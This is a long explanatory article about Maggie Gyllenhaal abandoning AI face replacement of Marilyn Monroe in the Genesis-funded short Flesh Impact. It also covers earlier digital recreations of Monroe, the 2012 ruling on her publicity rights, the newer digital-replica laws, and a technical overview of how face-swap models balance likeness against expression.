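# Maggie Gyllenhaal's abandoned AI version of Marilyn Monroe in the short film Flesh Impact

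## The film, the people and what was said in Venice

On Friday 4 September 2026, at a symposium during the Venice Film Festival, the American director and actress Maggie Gyllenhaal said that she had tried using artificial intelligence in *Flesh Impact*, her new short film about Marilyn Monroe. The plan was to train a model on Monroe's old films and lay her face over that of Dakota Johnson, who plays her as a younger woman. Gyllenhaal dropped the AI because "it fundamentally did not work," CP24's *Director Maggie Gyllenhaal ditched AI for Marilyn Monroe film* (2026) reported. George Clooney told the same event that he had seen AI-made videos of himself and Barack Obama in conversations that never happened, according to TechRadar's *I've seen AIs of me sitting with Obama talking about insane things*. He asked how anyone would know that a video of Vladimir Putin announcing a nuclear strike on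 the United States was fake.

Finch & Partners and the Hollywood talent agency CAA organised the symposium, called The Future of Creativity, and the British journalist Emily Maitlis moderated it. Screen Daily (2026) listed directors, producers and the composer Alexandre Desplat among the speakers, along with people from well outside the film business, including the cardinal who heads the Vatican's culture and education department and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. Much of the talk was about jobs, which speakers expected AI to destroy on a large scale.

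Gyllenhaal had found a copied face useless, while Clooney was afraid of copied faces that nobody can tell from real ones. These views are compatible because they concern different uses of the technology. A fake news clip does its damage if enough people believe it for an hour, but Gyllenhaal wanted a performance that would move an audience, and a face can look convincing without doing that.

### Gyllenhaal and Clooney

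Gyllenhaal was president of the festival's international jury, which awards the Golden Lion for best film, and she also had a film of her own to show. Many people know her as an actress, from *Secretary* and *The Dark Knight*. La Biennale di Venezia's *Maggie Gyllenhaal President of the Venezia 83 international jury* (2026) also covers her directing, which before *Flesh Impact* included two features: *The Lost Daughter*, an adaptation of an Elena Ferrante novel that won the screenplay prize at Venice in 2021, and *The Bride!*, a continuation of the Frankenstein story that came out in March 2026. Johnson had acted in *The Lost Daughter*.

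Clooney, an actor who has also directed nine films, was in Venice to receive the Golden Lion for Lifetime Achievement, which La Biennale di Venezia had announced in *George Clooney Golden Lion for Lifetime Achievement* (2026). He accepted it on opening night, two days before the symposium. By then he had brought up deepfakes of himself at a press conference that Screen Daily covered.

### What happens in *Flesh Impact*

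Monroe died in 1962, aged 36. In *Flesh Impact* she is 100, and she walks unannounced into a New York theatre to audition for a part meant for a beautiful 25-year-old woman. Ellen Burstyn, who was 93 at the premiere, plays her. The man running the auditions (Peter Sarsgaard, Gyllenhaal's husband) points out the mismatch, but she carries on. The play is by Tennessee Williams, and she performs a speech from his *Orpheus Descending*, according to The Upcoming's *Venice Film Festival 2026* (2026).

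Monroe also talks in her monologue about her orphaned childhood, bad marriages, abuse by the film studios and enormous fame, while Johnson appears in short flashes as the Monroe of those years (Tracy, 2026, *Maggie Gyllenhaal Gives Marilyn Monroe Her Next Act*). Gyllenhaal said in an interview, A Rabbit's Foot's *Flesh Impact*, that most of the stories and quotations are real. The premise is fictional, and Gyllenhaal has described it in two ways. In that interview, Monroe is "back from the dead at 100", but at a screening in South Korea in October, Gyllenhaal spoke of a Monroe who had gone on living.

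Nobody knows what Monroe would have looked like at 100, so there is no footage to compare with Burstyn's version, and Gyllenhaal said that this freed her from having to imitate Monroe. But Johnson plays Monroe at an age when she was filmed constantly, and anyone who has seen *Some Like It Hot* can compare the two. So it makes sense that the AI trial concerned Johnson's scenes, which offered a famous face to match and plenty of footage to work from. In the version that audiences saw, Johnson has bleached hair and her own face. The Upcoming's reviewer noticed that both actresses wear soft pink lipstick instead of Monroe's trademark red.

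The title is an old phrase for Monroe's effect on screen, where she seemed so physically present that viewers felt they could touch her. Cineccentric's *Flesh Impact (short film)* (2026) credits the phrase to Billy Wilder, who directed her in *Some Like It Hot*. Tracy says only that Wilder "reportedly" used it. Burstyn's Monroe replies "And everybody did" to the line about touching her.

### Credits, premiere and running time

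Gyllenhaal wrote and directed the film. The fourth main member of the cast is Sepideh Moafi, known from the hospital series *The Pitt*. The carmaker Genesis, which presented the film, emphasized in its press release, *First Look Images Unveiled for "Flesh Impact"* (2026), that several of the crew came from large features. Lawrence Sher, the cinematographer, had shot *The Bride!*, Affonso Gonçalves had edited *Hamnet*, and Karen Murphy had designed *Elvis*. The producers were William Green for The Cut, Michelle Ross for Superprime, and Nicolette Spencer and Melissa Moore for the advertising agency Innocean. La Biennale di Venezia's *Flesh Impact* adds Dickon Hinchliffe for the music and Tara DeMarco for visual effects. Effects credits are ordinary on films of this kind, so DeMarco's is not evidence that any of the AI work survived.

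*Flesh Impact* premiered on Monday 7 September, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. This was three days after the symposium, so the public had not yet seen the film when Gyllenhaal described what she had cut from it. The festival used the screening to honour Burstyn, who received a Golden Lion for Lifetime Achievement. The film screened out of competition, and Gyllenhaal's jury had no say over it because they judged only the feature-length films in the main competition. The Asian premiere followed in October at the Busan festival in South Korea.

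Sources disagree on the film's length, but 17 minutes is better supported than 22. Most reports give 17, as does the festival's brief Italian listing, La Biennale di Venezia's *Flesh Impact* (2026). Tracy, writing from Busan after the October screening, still gave 17. The festival page with the full credits gives 22, and La Biennale doesn't explain the difference.

### A carmaker's brand film

A headline about a director who "ditched AI for Marilyn Monroe film" is easy to misread. Gyllenhaal's previous film was a Warner Bros feature with Christian Bale and Penélope Cruz, so a reader could well assume that Flesh Impact was her next feature, with a Hollywood studio pushing her to use AI. CP24's report gives the film's length a few lines down, but not who paid for it.

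Genesis, the luxury-car brand of the South Korean company Hyundai, paid for the short. Its American arm, Genesis Motor America, commissioned it for the centenary of Monroe's birth. Marketing Brew's *Inside Genesis Motor America's brand film about Marilyn Monroe* calls it a brand film, the trade's term for a film that a company pays for to promote its name, usually with less direct selling than an advertisement. Genesis also wanted the film to coincide with the launch of a new car, a large electric SUV named the GV90. It unveiled the car on 19 August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Genesis unveils GV90 full-size, electric SUV featuring lounge-like cabin*. The film premiered less than three weeks later.

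In the film, Monroe arrives at the theatre in a GV90 and later has to break off her audition because of a problem charging it. Tracy calls the branding subtle. The Upcoming's reviewer thought Gyllenhaal had cleverly subverted the form of a commercial, but acknowledged that some viewers might still consider the film an ad.

The request to use AI came from the people behind a promotional short, who had a product to launch and no box office to worry about. The feature films that Gyllenhaal and others went on to discuss at the symposium have budgets in the millions. Her experience therefore offers some evidence about the tool, but weaker evidence about what a studio would do with it when there is much more money at stake.

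### Face replacement and video generation

CP24 reported that Gyllenhaal had abandoned "AI video-generation technology", but she described something narrower, face replacement. "We then put her face on Dakota's face," she said, in the fuller quotation that The A.V. Club's *Maggie Gyllenhaal tinkered with AI on her new Marilyn Monroe short film* relayed from Variety. She similarly told A Rabbit's Foot that the idea was a version of Monroe's face that could go over Johnson's. Face replacement changes the face in filmed footage to another person's, or to a younger version of the same person's, and keeps the performer's movements. Video generation uses a model to make new moving images from text, pictures or other video.

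Suppose a director wants a shot of Monroe crossing a stage, stopping, and laughing at something off camera. With video generation, she could type a description of the shot, perhaps add a photograph of Monroe, and have the model produce the stage, the dress, the walk and the laugh, so no one would have to perform the scene. If the laugh came too early, she could change the description and try again.

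Face replacement requires an actress, a camera and a set. The crew films Johnson as she crosses the stage, stops and laughs. Software then replaces her face with Monroe's in each frame, while trying to preserve the direction of her gaze and the movement of her mouth. Johnson's walk and her half-second pause before laughing remain, but some of her facial expression can be lost.

Video generation and face replacement can overlap, because some video-generation models accept filmed footage as a starting point and can be used to replace a face. Gyllenhaal did not name the software in any of these accounts, so CP24 may have been right about the type of program. Its phrase is still misleading, because it suggests that a computer invented Monroe's scenes from nothing, when Johnson had acted them.

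Gyllenhaal put a copied face over a performance she already liked, and preferred the performance without it. She had not asked a model to create a performance. CP24's report treats her statement as a sign of the current limits of AI video in general, but a person could accept her account and still think that generated video is good, or soon will be, at other things.

### Four terms

A few words come up constantly in arguments about AI and actors, and people often use them loosely.

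A person's likeness is their recognisable face, voice or body, treated as something that others can copy, license or protect. Actors have always sold performances, but an actor who sells their likeness lets someone else make the performance. Gyllenhaal told the symposium, with some distaste, that a person she respected had suggested she ask actors who trusted her for their likenesses.

A digital replica is a computer-made likeness of a real, identifiable person, living or dead, that appears to perform. The discarded version of *Flesh Impact* involved a digital replica, even though a living actress did the acting, because the person on screen would have appeared to be Monroe.

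A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or sound that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Taken literally, this definition includes the discarded AI Monroe, since the real Monroe never auditioned at 100 or recalled her youth while doing so. In practice, most people use the word only for material that could deceive. Cinema audiences know that Monroe is dead and that the film is fiction, whereas the videos that frighten Clooney look like news and reach people who have no reason to expect fiction. The same technique can produce both, so whether people call a clip a deepfake depends a good deal on where it appears and what viewers have been told about it.

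Licensed training data means films or images that a developer uses to train a model with the rights holders' permission. In training, roughly, a model adjusts itself over many examples until it can reproduce their patterns, in this case Monroe's face from many angles and in many moods. Gyllenhaal stressed that her commissioners were using "licensable AI", not OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that they had trained it on Monroe films licensed by the production. She did not say which films. The A.V. Club mentions *Some Like It Hot* and *Niagara*, but only as examples of what the material might have been.

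By 2026 permission of this kind had become a selling point. Venice Production Bridge's *Hollywood's Current Debate*, a notice for a panel at the Venice festival's industry market, promotes Moonvalley's model Marey as the first high-quality AI video generator trained only on licensed data. Nothing connects Marey to *Flesh Impact*, but the pitch suggests why a carmaker concerned about its reputation might have felt safe asking for AI.

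A film licence covers the footage, but the rights to a face in that footage can belong to someone else. Genesis announced that its short had the "blessings" of Authentic Brands Group, the company that holds Monroe's estate.

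## Digital versions of Marilyn Monroe before 2026, and who controls her face

Researchers and advertisers had been making digital versions of Monroe for almost forty years before Gyllenhaal tried it. Some had a deal with Monroe's estate, and others apparently did not ask anyone for permission. It is hard to say whose permission they needed, because in 2012 a US appeals court ruled that the estate had never inherited the right to her image that it was trying to enforce.

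### From a Montreal café to a chatbot

In 1987 Nadia Magnenat Thalmann and Daniel Thalmann, two Swiss computer-graphics researchers working in Montreal, finished a short film called *Rendez-vous in Montreal*. According to the magazine Compute! (1991), the film's Monroe and Humphrey Bogart are bored with the afterlife and come back to earth to meet at a café. Bogart finds a Monroe made of stone and kisses her to life. In *S1:E1*, Magnenat Thalmann agreed with an interviewer that nobody had depicted specific people in computer graphics before.

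The Thalmanns built their actors in software they called Human Factory. *The Making of a Film with Synthetic Actors* (Magnenat-Thalmann, 1988) explains that they animated the body, hands and face separately. *The Direction of Synthetic Actors in the Film Rendez-Vous a Montreal* (Magnenat-Thalmann and Thalmann, 1987) describes the "abstract muscle action" procedures they used for the faces, which are routines that each roughly imitate a muscle's effect on the face. On an earlier film, the team had to write a new program for every change, but for this one they made an interactive system that designers could use themselves. They worked through Christmas to finish because an association of Canadian engineers wanted to show the film at its centenary.

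The filmmakers don't seem to have gotten permission to use the stars' faces. After the release, Bogart's estate told them they had no right to model him. Magnenat Thalmann replied that they were researchers and weren't selling the film, and by her account the estate was satisfied. She did not mention hearing from Monroe's estate. In 1991, a writer for Compute! said the film looked "positively Stone Age" but still got a thrill from seeing the two stars together.

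According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Resurrecting the Dead With Computer Graphics*, journalists in the 1990s often picked Monroe when they imagined computers reviving dead actors. Advertisers did this before Hollywood. In about 2011 Dior released a perfume commercial, directed by Jean-Jacques Annaud, in which Charlize Theron gets ready backstage at a Versailles fashion show among digital recreations of Monroe, Grace Kelly and Marlene Dietrich. Stéphane Pivron, who worked on the effects, said in Computer Graphics World's *The Mill creates impressive face replacements to evoke timeless elegance* (2023) that the team made the faces entirely with computer graphics. He said the process was very long and the result was convincing but "lacked a bit of life in the end". He did not mention who had given permission to use the faces.

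A 2016 Snickers Super Bowl commercial restaged the scene from *The Seven Year Itch* in which Monroe's white dress blows up over a subway grate. Willem Dafoe wears the dress and complains until someone hands him a chocolate bar, then turns back into Monroe. In its announcement, the company puts a trademark sign after her name almost every time, which suggests a deal with the estate, but it doesn't name a licensor or explain how the realistic Monroe at the end was made.

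Soul Machines (2024), a company that makes animated characters for businesses, developed the chatbot Digital Marilyn in partnership with Monroe's estate, Authentic Brands Group, so there is no doubt that it had permission. The company presented the chatbot in March 2024 at SXSW, a festival in Austin, Texas. Users could talk to an animated Monroe, who answered in real time in an imitation of her voice. The system used GPT-3.5, one of OpenAI's language models, according to License Global's *Soul Machines to Unveil Digital Marilyn Monroe at SXSW 2024* (2024). The estate had therefore allowed her face to be used in a product that relied on OpenAI two years before Gyllenhaal assured her audience in Venice that her film's AI did not come from that company.

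Fox News' *AI-generated Marilyn Monroe chatbot raises ethical questions on using dead celebrities' likeness* quoted Dana Carpenter, an Authentic executive, as saying at the time that Monroe "can never be replaced or duplicated" but that Digital Marilyn would let new generations of fans engage with her. Soul Machines went into receivership on 5 February 2026, Hunter (2026) reported in *Soul Machines in receivership*, but the project shows that Authentic had no objection in principle to a digital Monroe.

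### Why the estate lost in 2012

The right of publicity is the legal right to control commercial use of a person's name and likeness. It varies by US state, and only some states extend it past death. When Monroe died on 5 August 1962, New York, California and Indiana did not recognise the right for dead people. California created one in 1984. According to the law professor Ochoa (2012), in *Marilyn Monroe’s Image is Cast Into the Public Domain*, Indiana followed in 1994 with a right that lasts a hundred years, largely at the urging of CMG Worldwide, a celebrity marketing firm based there. CMG later licensed Monroe's image for her estate.

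Monroe signed her will in January 1961, and it did not mention the right to control commercial use of her image after her death, which did not yet exist. After specific gifts, she left a quarter of what remained to her psychiatrist, Marianne Kris, and most of the rest to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg. His share passed to his third wife, Anna, who had never met Monroe and came to manage the estate's company, Marilyn Monroe LLC. In March 2005 this company and CMG sued the businesses that owned two photographers' pictures of Monroe, arguing that they needed the estate's permission to sell the pictures commercially. One of the businesses, the Milton H. Greene Archives, countersued, asking the court to declare that the estate did not own the right.

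The estate's first problem was that Monroe's will could not have left anyone a right that legislators created decades after her death, as a district court in California held in May 2007. The estate lobbied legislators, and California amended its law within five months. Under the amendment, the right counts as having existed when the person died, and it can pass through the clause of a will that covers whatever the other clauses don't. The bill names the court orders that its supporters wanted to undo.

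That helped only if California law applied. The court had to determine what Monroe's will had passed on under the law of her domicile, the permanent legal home of which a person can have only one. If that was California, the estate had a valuable right, but if it was New York, where the legislature had turned down the estate's request for a similar law, the right had ended with her death.

The facts could have supported either conclusion. Monroe kept a furnished apartment and staff in New York, but she had bought a house in Los Angeles, where she lived for the last months of her life and died. Ochoa thought the outcome would be "far from clear" if a court had considered the question afresh.

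However, the estate had maintained for forty years that Monroe's legal home was New York. Judge Wardlaw (2012) reviewed the record in *Milton H. Greene Archives, Inc. v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In the 1960s, Monroe's executor sent California's tax appraiser sworn statements from her friends and staff that she meant to return to New York. As a result, the estate paid only $777.63 in California inheritance tax. Anna Strasberg relied on the New York domicile again in 1992, when a woman who said she was Monroe's daughter claimed half the estate. New York law gave the woman no case, though California law might have.

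Wardlaw therefore applied judicial estoppel, a rule that stops someone from winning one case with an argument and then winning another with its opposite, and called this "a textbook case". The estate could no longer claim that Monroe's home was in California, so New York law applied. Under that law, Monroe had no right of publicity to leave. The claim under Indiana's hundred-year law failed too, because Indiana's rules pointed to the law of her domicile.

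The court never held a trial on where Monroe meant to live, and the estate lost because of its own earlier statements. Strictly, the ruling bound only the estate and the photographers' businesses, but Ochoa expected that anyone else the estate sued could rely on it. A lot of money was at stake, as Forbes had put Monroe's 2011 earnings at $27 million, third among dead celebrities.

### What Authentic Brands Group can license

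Authentic and a partner acquired the intellectual property of Marilyn Monroe LLC at the end of 2010, while the appeal was pending, reportedly for $30 million, according to Buyouts' *Target*. The district court had already ruled against the estate, but Authentic's chief executive, Jamie Salter, described the property as including Monroe's name, image and likeness. After the 2012 ruling, that description is too broad if he meant that nobody could show her face without paying.

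Authentic was also making contracts that did not depend on the appeal. In June 2011 it signed exclusive agreements to represent the Monroe photographs of Milton H. Greene, Tom Kelley and Bernard of Hollywood, according to Authentic Brands Group's *ABG Obtains Exclusive Use of Marilyn Monroe Photographs* (2011). The businesses behind Greene's and Kelley's photographs were the estate's opponents in the lawsuit and later won the appeal, but a company that wanted to use those photographs would still have had to deal with Authentic.

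The estate's company had registered "Marilyn Monroe" as a trademark for a wide range of goods and services. A trademark mainly stops other sellers from confusing customers about who made or approved a product, and does not give its owner control over every mention or picture of a person. Federal law also allows a claim for false endorsement when a seller misleads people into thinking that a celebrity, or the owner of a dead celebrity's rights, has approved something.

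AVELA, a company that licenses nostalgic pictures for clothes and glassware, argued in court that the estate's trademark claims were "a thinly veiled attempt to assert a right that does not exist", meaning the lost right of publicity. Judge Katherine Polk Failla disagreed in 2015 and let the estate's false endorsement claim go ahead. She reasoned that such a claim requires proof that consumers were confused, while a right of publicity does not, according to Techdirt's *Marilyn Monroe Estate Trying To Use Trademark To Enforce Publicity Rights* (2015). In 2017 she also let AVELA argue that Monroe's name had become too generic to be a trademark. Failla (2019), in *A.V.E.L.A., Inc. v. The Estate of Marilyn Monroe, LLC et al*, was still asking the two sides when they could come to trial, so the estate could still make a serious legal threat but wasn't certain to win.

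Authentic can also offer things that have little to do with Monroe's face. In summer 2026 it helped Genesis put on a free exhibition in New York with some of Monroe's belongings, audio recordings and a recreation of her library, according to MediaPost's *Genesis House Presents Marilyn Monroe Exhibit*. It can sell approval too, including promotion from Monroe's verified Instagram account. The law professor Gilden calls Monroe a highly paid celebrity endorser almost sixty years after her death, and points out that the people who control her "estate" have no personal connection to her.

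The copyright in Monroe's films generally belongs to the studios or the companies that have bought their catalogues. Her estate received a share of the profits from *Some Like It Hot* and *The Misfits*, but that doesn't include the power to license the footage. If Gyllenhaal's production licensed Monroe's films to train a model, as she said, the licences should have come from the copyright owners.

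### The newer laws on digital replicas

Since the 2012 ruling, California and New York have passed laws about digital replicas of dead people. Neither law appears to give Authentic control over a digital Monroe, for a different reason in each state. This is an inference from the wording of the laws and from the ruling, which did not involve a digital replica.

New York gave dead performers a right of publicity in a law that took effect in May 2021. It covers only people who were domiciled in New York when they died, so the estate's old argument that Monroe's home was there would now help it. But the New York Legislature's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* bars suits over any use more than forty years after the person's death. For Monroe, that period ended in August 2002, almost nineteen years before the law took effect. The time limit mentions a person's likeness but doesn't name digital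 replicas. It very probably covers them too, because the law defines a replica as a realistic representation of someone's voice or visual likeness.

In December 2025 New York made the law stricter for the people it protects. Previously, a film-maker was liable for a replica in a scripted film only if it played a fictional character and was likely to deceive the public into thinking the rights holder had agreed. A conspicuous disclaimer was enough to avoid liability, according to MSK's *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025). The amendment removed all of those conditions but kept the forty-year limit.

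California's law protects people for seventy years after death, which for Monroe would mean until August 2032, and it applies to people who died before it existed. Until recently it covered mainly merchandise and advertising, and it exempted films made as entertainment. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) added a separate rule for digital replicas in films and recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes one without consent owes at least $10,000, or the actual damages if they are higher. The law's definition of a dead celebrity doesn't require that the person lived in California.

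But someone has to own the right before anyone can give or refuse consent. Under the California law, the right passes through the dead person's will or contracts, or to their family. Authentic's claim comes through Monroe's will, and the Ninth Circuit held that, under New York law, she had no such right to leave. A new rule about replicas would not obviously change this.

Authentic could still argue the point. Wardlaw expressly declined to rule on the scope of California's law, and Ochoa warned that other states might not follow the law of Monroe's domicile for uses within their own borders. His example was Washington State, whose law purports to cover any use made there, wherever the celebrity lived. California's law does apply to acts in California, so a film-maker there would take some risk by copying Monroe's face, though the estate would start from a bad position.

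### Biographical films and the sponsor's car

Even if a court had let Authentic sue under one of these laws, the filmmakers would have had a good defence for the discarded AI version, because both states make exceptions for films about the person portrayed. New York exempts a replica that represents a dead performer "as themself", even with some fictionalization. California has a similar exception for documentary, historical or biographical treatments, unless the makers intend to create, and do create, the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part.

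The film's premise, in which Monroe auditions at 100, stretches the "some" fictionalization that the biographical exception allows. But the AI was for Johnson's scenes, which accompany mostly true stories from Monroe's life, so it fits the exception better than the premise suggests. It would also be hard to argue that Gyllenhaal was passing the scenes off as authentic recordings, because the film advertised Johnson as its star.

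The car is a bigger problem. In both states, corporate sponsorship alone doesn't mean a film needs consent, and in New York neither does product placement. A film loses this protection if its use of the dead person is so directly connected to the product that it amounts to advertising. That depends on the facts of each case, and a lawyer for the estate could cite the GV90's part in the plot as evidence of such a connection.

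This argument would apply equally to the finished film, in which Johnson has her own face, because the rules on advertising cover a person's name and likeness however the advertiser reproduces them, with or without AI.

### The permissions that *Flesh Impact* needed

No court has considered *Flesh Impact*, so any account of what the film legally needed is an inference, and this one covers only American law. The film also screened in Italy and South Korea, which have their own rules.

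The production needed to deal with whoever owned the Monroe films it wanted to copy. Whether training an AI model on a film requires a licence is still in dispute in the United States, and a developer could argue that it is fair use, an exception to copyright. A licence made that argument unnecessary. With or without AI, the production probably also needed permission for the speech from *Orpheus Descending*, a 1957 play still in copyright.

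The film probably needed nobody's permission to use Monroe's face. In New York the time for a claim had run out, and in California Authentic would have had to overcome first the 2012 ruling and then the exception for biographical films. An independent film-maker with no sponsor and no interest in merchandise might reasonably have gone ahead without asking, although a cautious insurer might not have liked it.

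Genesis had much better reasons to ask for Authentic's approval. The two companies were holding an exhibition together that same summer, and a centenary tribute would have looked odd if the owner of Monroe's brand had publicly objected. Genesis was also selling a car, and viewers who see Monroe get out of a GV90 might well assume that her estate had endorsed it. False endorsement is a federal claim that doesn't depend on where she lived in 1962. It was probably the strongest claim Authentic could have brought, and Authentic's approval of the film removed that risk.

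## How film-makers replace one face with another, and where it had worked by 2026

Once a production has permission to copy a star's films, it still needs software that can put her face on another performer. The face on screen has to look like the star's while doing what the performer's face did. Developers can often improve the likeness at the expense of the match to the performance, or the reverse.

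In the examples below, A is the performer, Johnson, and B is the new face, Monroe. Gyllenhaal's production may have used a different method.

### One encoder and two decoders

The design behind the first deepfakes came from an anonymous Reddit user in 2017. One neural network, the encoder, compresses a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and another, the decoder, turns those numbers back into a picture. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) explains that the Reddit user's program had one encoder and a separate decoder for each person.

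To train it, a developer collects a large number of pictures of each woman's face. The pictures don't have to match, so nobody needs a photograph of Monroe with the same expression as Johnson. Each picture of Johnson goes through E and then through Johnson's decoder, D_A, which produces a copy of it. Each picture of Monroe goes through the same E and then through her own decoder, D_B. The reconstruction loss measures how far the copies are from the originals:

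loss for A = |x_A − D_A(E(x_A))|

loss for B = |x_B − D_B(E(x_B))|

Here x_A is a picture of Johnson, x_B is a picture of Monroe, and the bars stand for the absolute difference between the pixels, as in *Celeb-DF* (2019). A pixel with a brightness of 0.60 in the original and 0.55 in the copy adds 0.05 to the loss. Training adjusts all three networks a little at a time to reduce both losses.

To swap the faces, the film-maker feeds in a frame of Johnson but uses Monroe's decoder:

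swapped frame = D_B(E(x_A))

The result should be Monroe's face with Johnson's expression. This works because both decoders use the code from E, so the code mostly describes what the two women's pictures have in common, such as how far the mouth is open, where the head is pointing and where the light comes from. The shape of Monroe's nose and jaw can be stored in D_B, since that decoder only produces pictures of her.

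However, neither loss measures a swapped picture. The program is trained only to copy Johnson as Johnson and Monroe as Monroe, and the swap is a by-product. If some of Johnson's face shape gets into the code, neither loss directly penalises it. Developers reduce this problem by randomly distorting the training faces, which helps the network fit a person's features onto faces of other shapes.

The networks handle only the face. Other software finds it in each frame, crops it, and pastes the new one back in with matching colours and a soft edge. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFaceLab*, packaged these steps into a free tool and said it could reach cinema quality. One of them, the effects artist Chris Umé, later co-founded Metaphysic, which made Tom Hanks look young in *Here*.

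### Generators that need only a photograph

The classic design must be retrained for every new pair of people. Most later systems avoid this by borrowing a network from face recognition. That network turns a photograph into an identity vector, a list of numbers that is nearly the same for any two pictures of one person and quite different for two strangers. A generator then combines Monroe's identity vector with the frame of Johnson to produce a new frame. The survey *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of feeding in the vector. SimSwap uses it to adjust the generator's internal signals at the point where the picture is most compressed, while other systems apply it repeatedly as the picture takes shape.

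Since no true picture of Monroe giving Johnson's performance exists, developers have to say in some other way what a good result would be. They do it with several losses at once. The exact set varies, but a typical one looks like this:

total loss = λ_id × identity loss + λ_exp × expression loss + λ_adv × adversarial loss

The developer chooses each weight λ. The identity loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the identity vectors of the output and Monroe's photograph. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated, so a perfect likeness has a loss of 0.

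The expression loss often uses a 3D face model to represent expressions as numbers. The model describes any face as an average face plus two sets of adjustments, one for the person's identity and one for their expression. The loss is the distance between the expression adjustments for the output and those for Johnson's frame. Such a model has a limited number of adjustments, and Li and colleagues note that it misses fine detail. They also describe a system whose developers added a loss for gaze direction because ordinary image losses capture the eyes poorly.

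The adversarial loss uses a second network, called a discriminator, which learns to tell generated faces from real ones. The generator's loss falls as the discriminator gets worse at recognising its pictures as generated. This pushes the output towards looking like a photograph, but not towards looking like a particular person.

### How the weights decide

Suppose a generator could produce either of two versions of a frame in which Johnson gives a small, crooked smile. The numbers are invented.

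Version P looks a lot like Monroe. Its identity similarity is 0.70, so its identity loss is 0.30. But the smile has become broader and more even, so its expression loss is 0.50. Version Q keeps the crooked smile, so its expression loss is 0.25. It also keeps something of Johnson's cheeks and mouth, so its identity similarity is 0.40 and its identity loss is 0.60. Both look equally real, so the adversarial loss is the same and can be left out.

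With both weights set to 1, P's total is 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 and Q's is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. The lower total wins, so the audience sees P, which looks more like Monroe but has the wrong smile. If the developer doubles the weight on expression, P's total rises to 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30 and Q's to 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, so Q wins. The two versions tie at an expression weight of 1.2, where the extra penalty for P's worse smile equals the extra penalty for Q's worse likeness.

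Training a real system adjusts the generator to lower the total over a huge number of frames, rather than choosing between two finished ones. The weights set a general tendency, so nobody chooses the balance for this particular smile. A better generator might produce a frame with both Monroe's face and the crooked smile, which would have a lower total than either P or Q at any weights. The trade-off comes from the limits of current systems, and there is no reason to think it is permanent.

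### The diffusion systems of 2025 and 2026

Older generators usually process a video one frame at a time. According to *GaussianSwap* (2026), they can't keep a face steady from one frame to the next, so it flickers or jitters. Many newer systems build on video diffusion models, which process a stretch of frames together.

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture or a video in steps. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, use a close relative of the technique known as flow matching. They compress a clip into a grid of numbers and mix it with noise:

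mixture = (1 − σ) × clean clip + σ × noise

The mixture is pure noise when σ is 1 and the clean clip when σ is 0. The model learns which direction leads from the noise to the clip. To make a new video, it starts from noise and moves in steps in the direction it predicts. Luo and colleagues' fastest versions take four steps.

The model also needs information about what the performer did. Some systems blank out her face and fill the hole using the new identity and a description of her pose and expression. They lose any detail the description omits, which is a serious drawback if that detail is a slight tightening around the eyes. Other systems give the model the whole original video. *DreamID-V* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and describes its system as the first video face swapper built on a diffusion transformer, the type of network behind many current video generators.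 The drawback is that the video includes the performer's own face, so the model can do fairly well by copying it.

These systems need pairs of videos that show the same performance with different faces. Such pairs hardly exist, so developers make them. They take a real clip, use an older program to put a stranger's face on it, and train the new model to turn the fake back into the real clip. The older program's mistakes are therefore only in the input, and the model is always trained to reproduce real footage.

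Luo and colleagues tested how strongly this training penalises a model that ignores the new face and copies its input. They made five versions of each of 64 real videos, using faces that ranged from the original person's to very different ones. Identity similarity varied by more than 0.75 across the versions, but the reconstruction error by less than 0.05. Slightly blurring a video, which leaves the person recognisable, produced an error of about 0.15. The ordinary loss therefore changes very little with whose face is on screen, because so much else in the picture stays the same.

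To solve this, they added an identity loss and made the reconstruction weight depend on the noise. The identity weight is always 0.1, while the reconstruction weight is 10 when σ is above 0.5 and 0.1 when it is lower. Their measurements allow a rough estimate of the effect. At high noise, copying the wrong face would increase the weighted reconstruction loss by up to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and the weighted identity loss by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. At low noise, the reconstruction increase would be only 0.005 and the identity increase would still be 0.075, so reconstruction matters most while the picture is forming and identity matters most while the model is refining the details.

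They also trained a version without the identity loss, which rewards the model for making the face look like the new person. Its identity similarity dropped from 0.573 to 0.241, but its expression error fell by about a fifth, from 2.526 to 2.014, and its errors for head pose and lighting fell too. As in the invented example, the model kept more of the performer's expression, at least by this measure, but mostly failed to change the face.

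### Measures and scores

Researchers mostly report the quantities already in the losses, which are identity similarity and expression error (the distance between two expressions). Pose error is the same kind of distance for head angle.

Consistency over time has no single standard measure. Li and colleagues use general image-recognition networks to compare each frame with the first frame and with the one just before it, then average the similarity. Many systems score about 98% on this measure for the face, so it doesn't distinguish them well. Luo and colleagues report the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the statistics of generated videos with those of real ones.

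Luo and colleagues tested seven systems on 200 short clips. StreamingSwap is their own.

| System | Identity similarity | Expression error | Pose error | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 0.735 | 2.624 | 6.084 | 28.6 |
| DreamID-V | 0.734 | 3.009 | 9.338 | 1.8 |
| StreamingSwap | 0.577 | 2.484 | 5.354 | 21.2 |
| BlendFace | 0.533 | 2.471 | 6.218 | 16.5 |
| VFace | 0.373 | 3.004 | 11.258 | 0.1 |
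| VividFace | 0.175 | 2.695 | 8.870 | 0.3 |
| FaceAdapter | 0.129 | 2.681 | 8.563 | 0.4 |

The table only partly supports the claim in *VFace* (2026), which introduced one of the systems listed, that there is a "critical trade-off" between preserving identity and preserving the performer's pose and expression. InSwapper and StreamingSwap fit that pattern, since InSwapper produces a closer likeness but loses some of the performance. But the bottom three systems are worse than InSwapper on every measure, so they don't gain a more faithful performance by giving up likeness. DreamID-V matches InSwapper's likeness almost exactly but strays much further from the performer's expression and pose.

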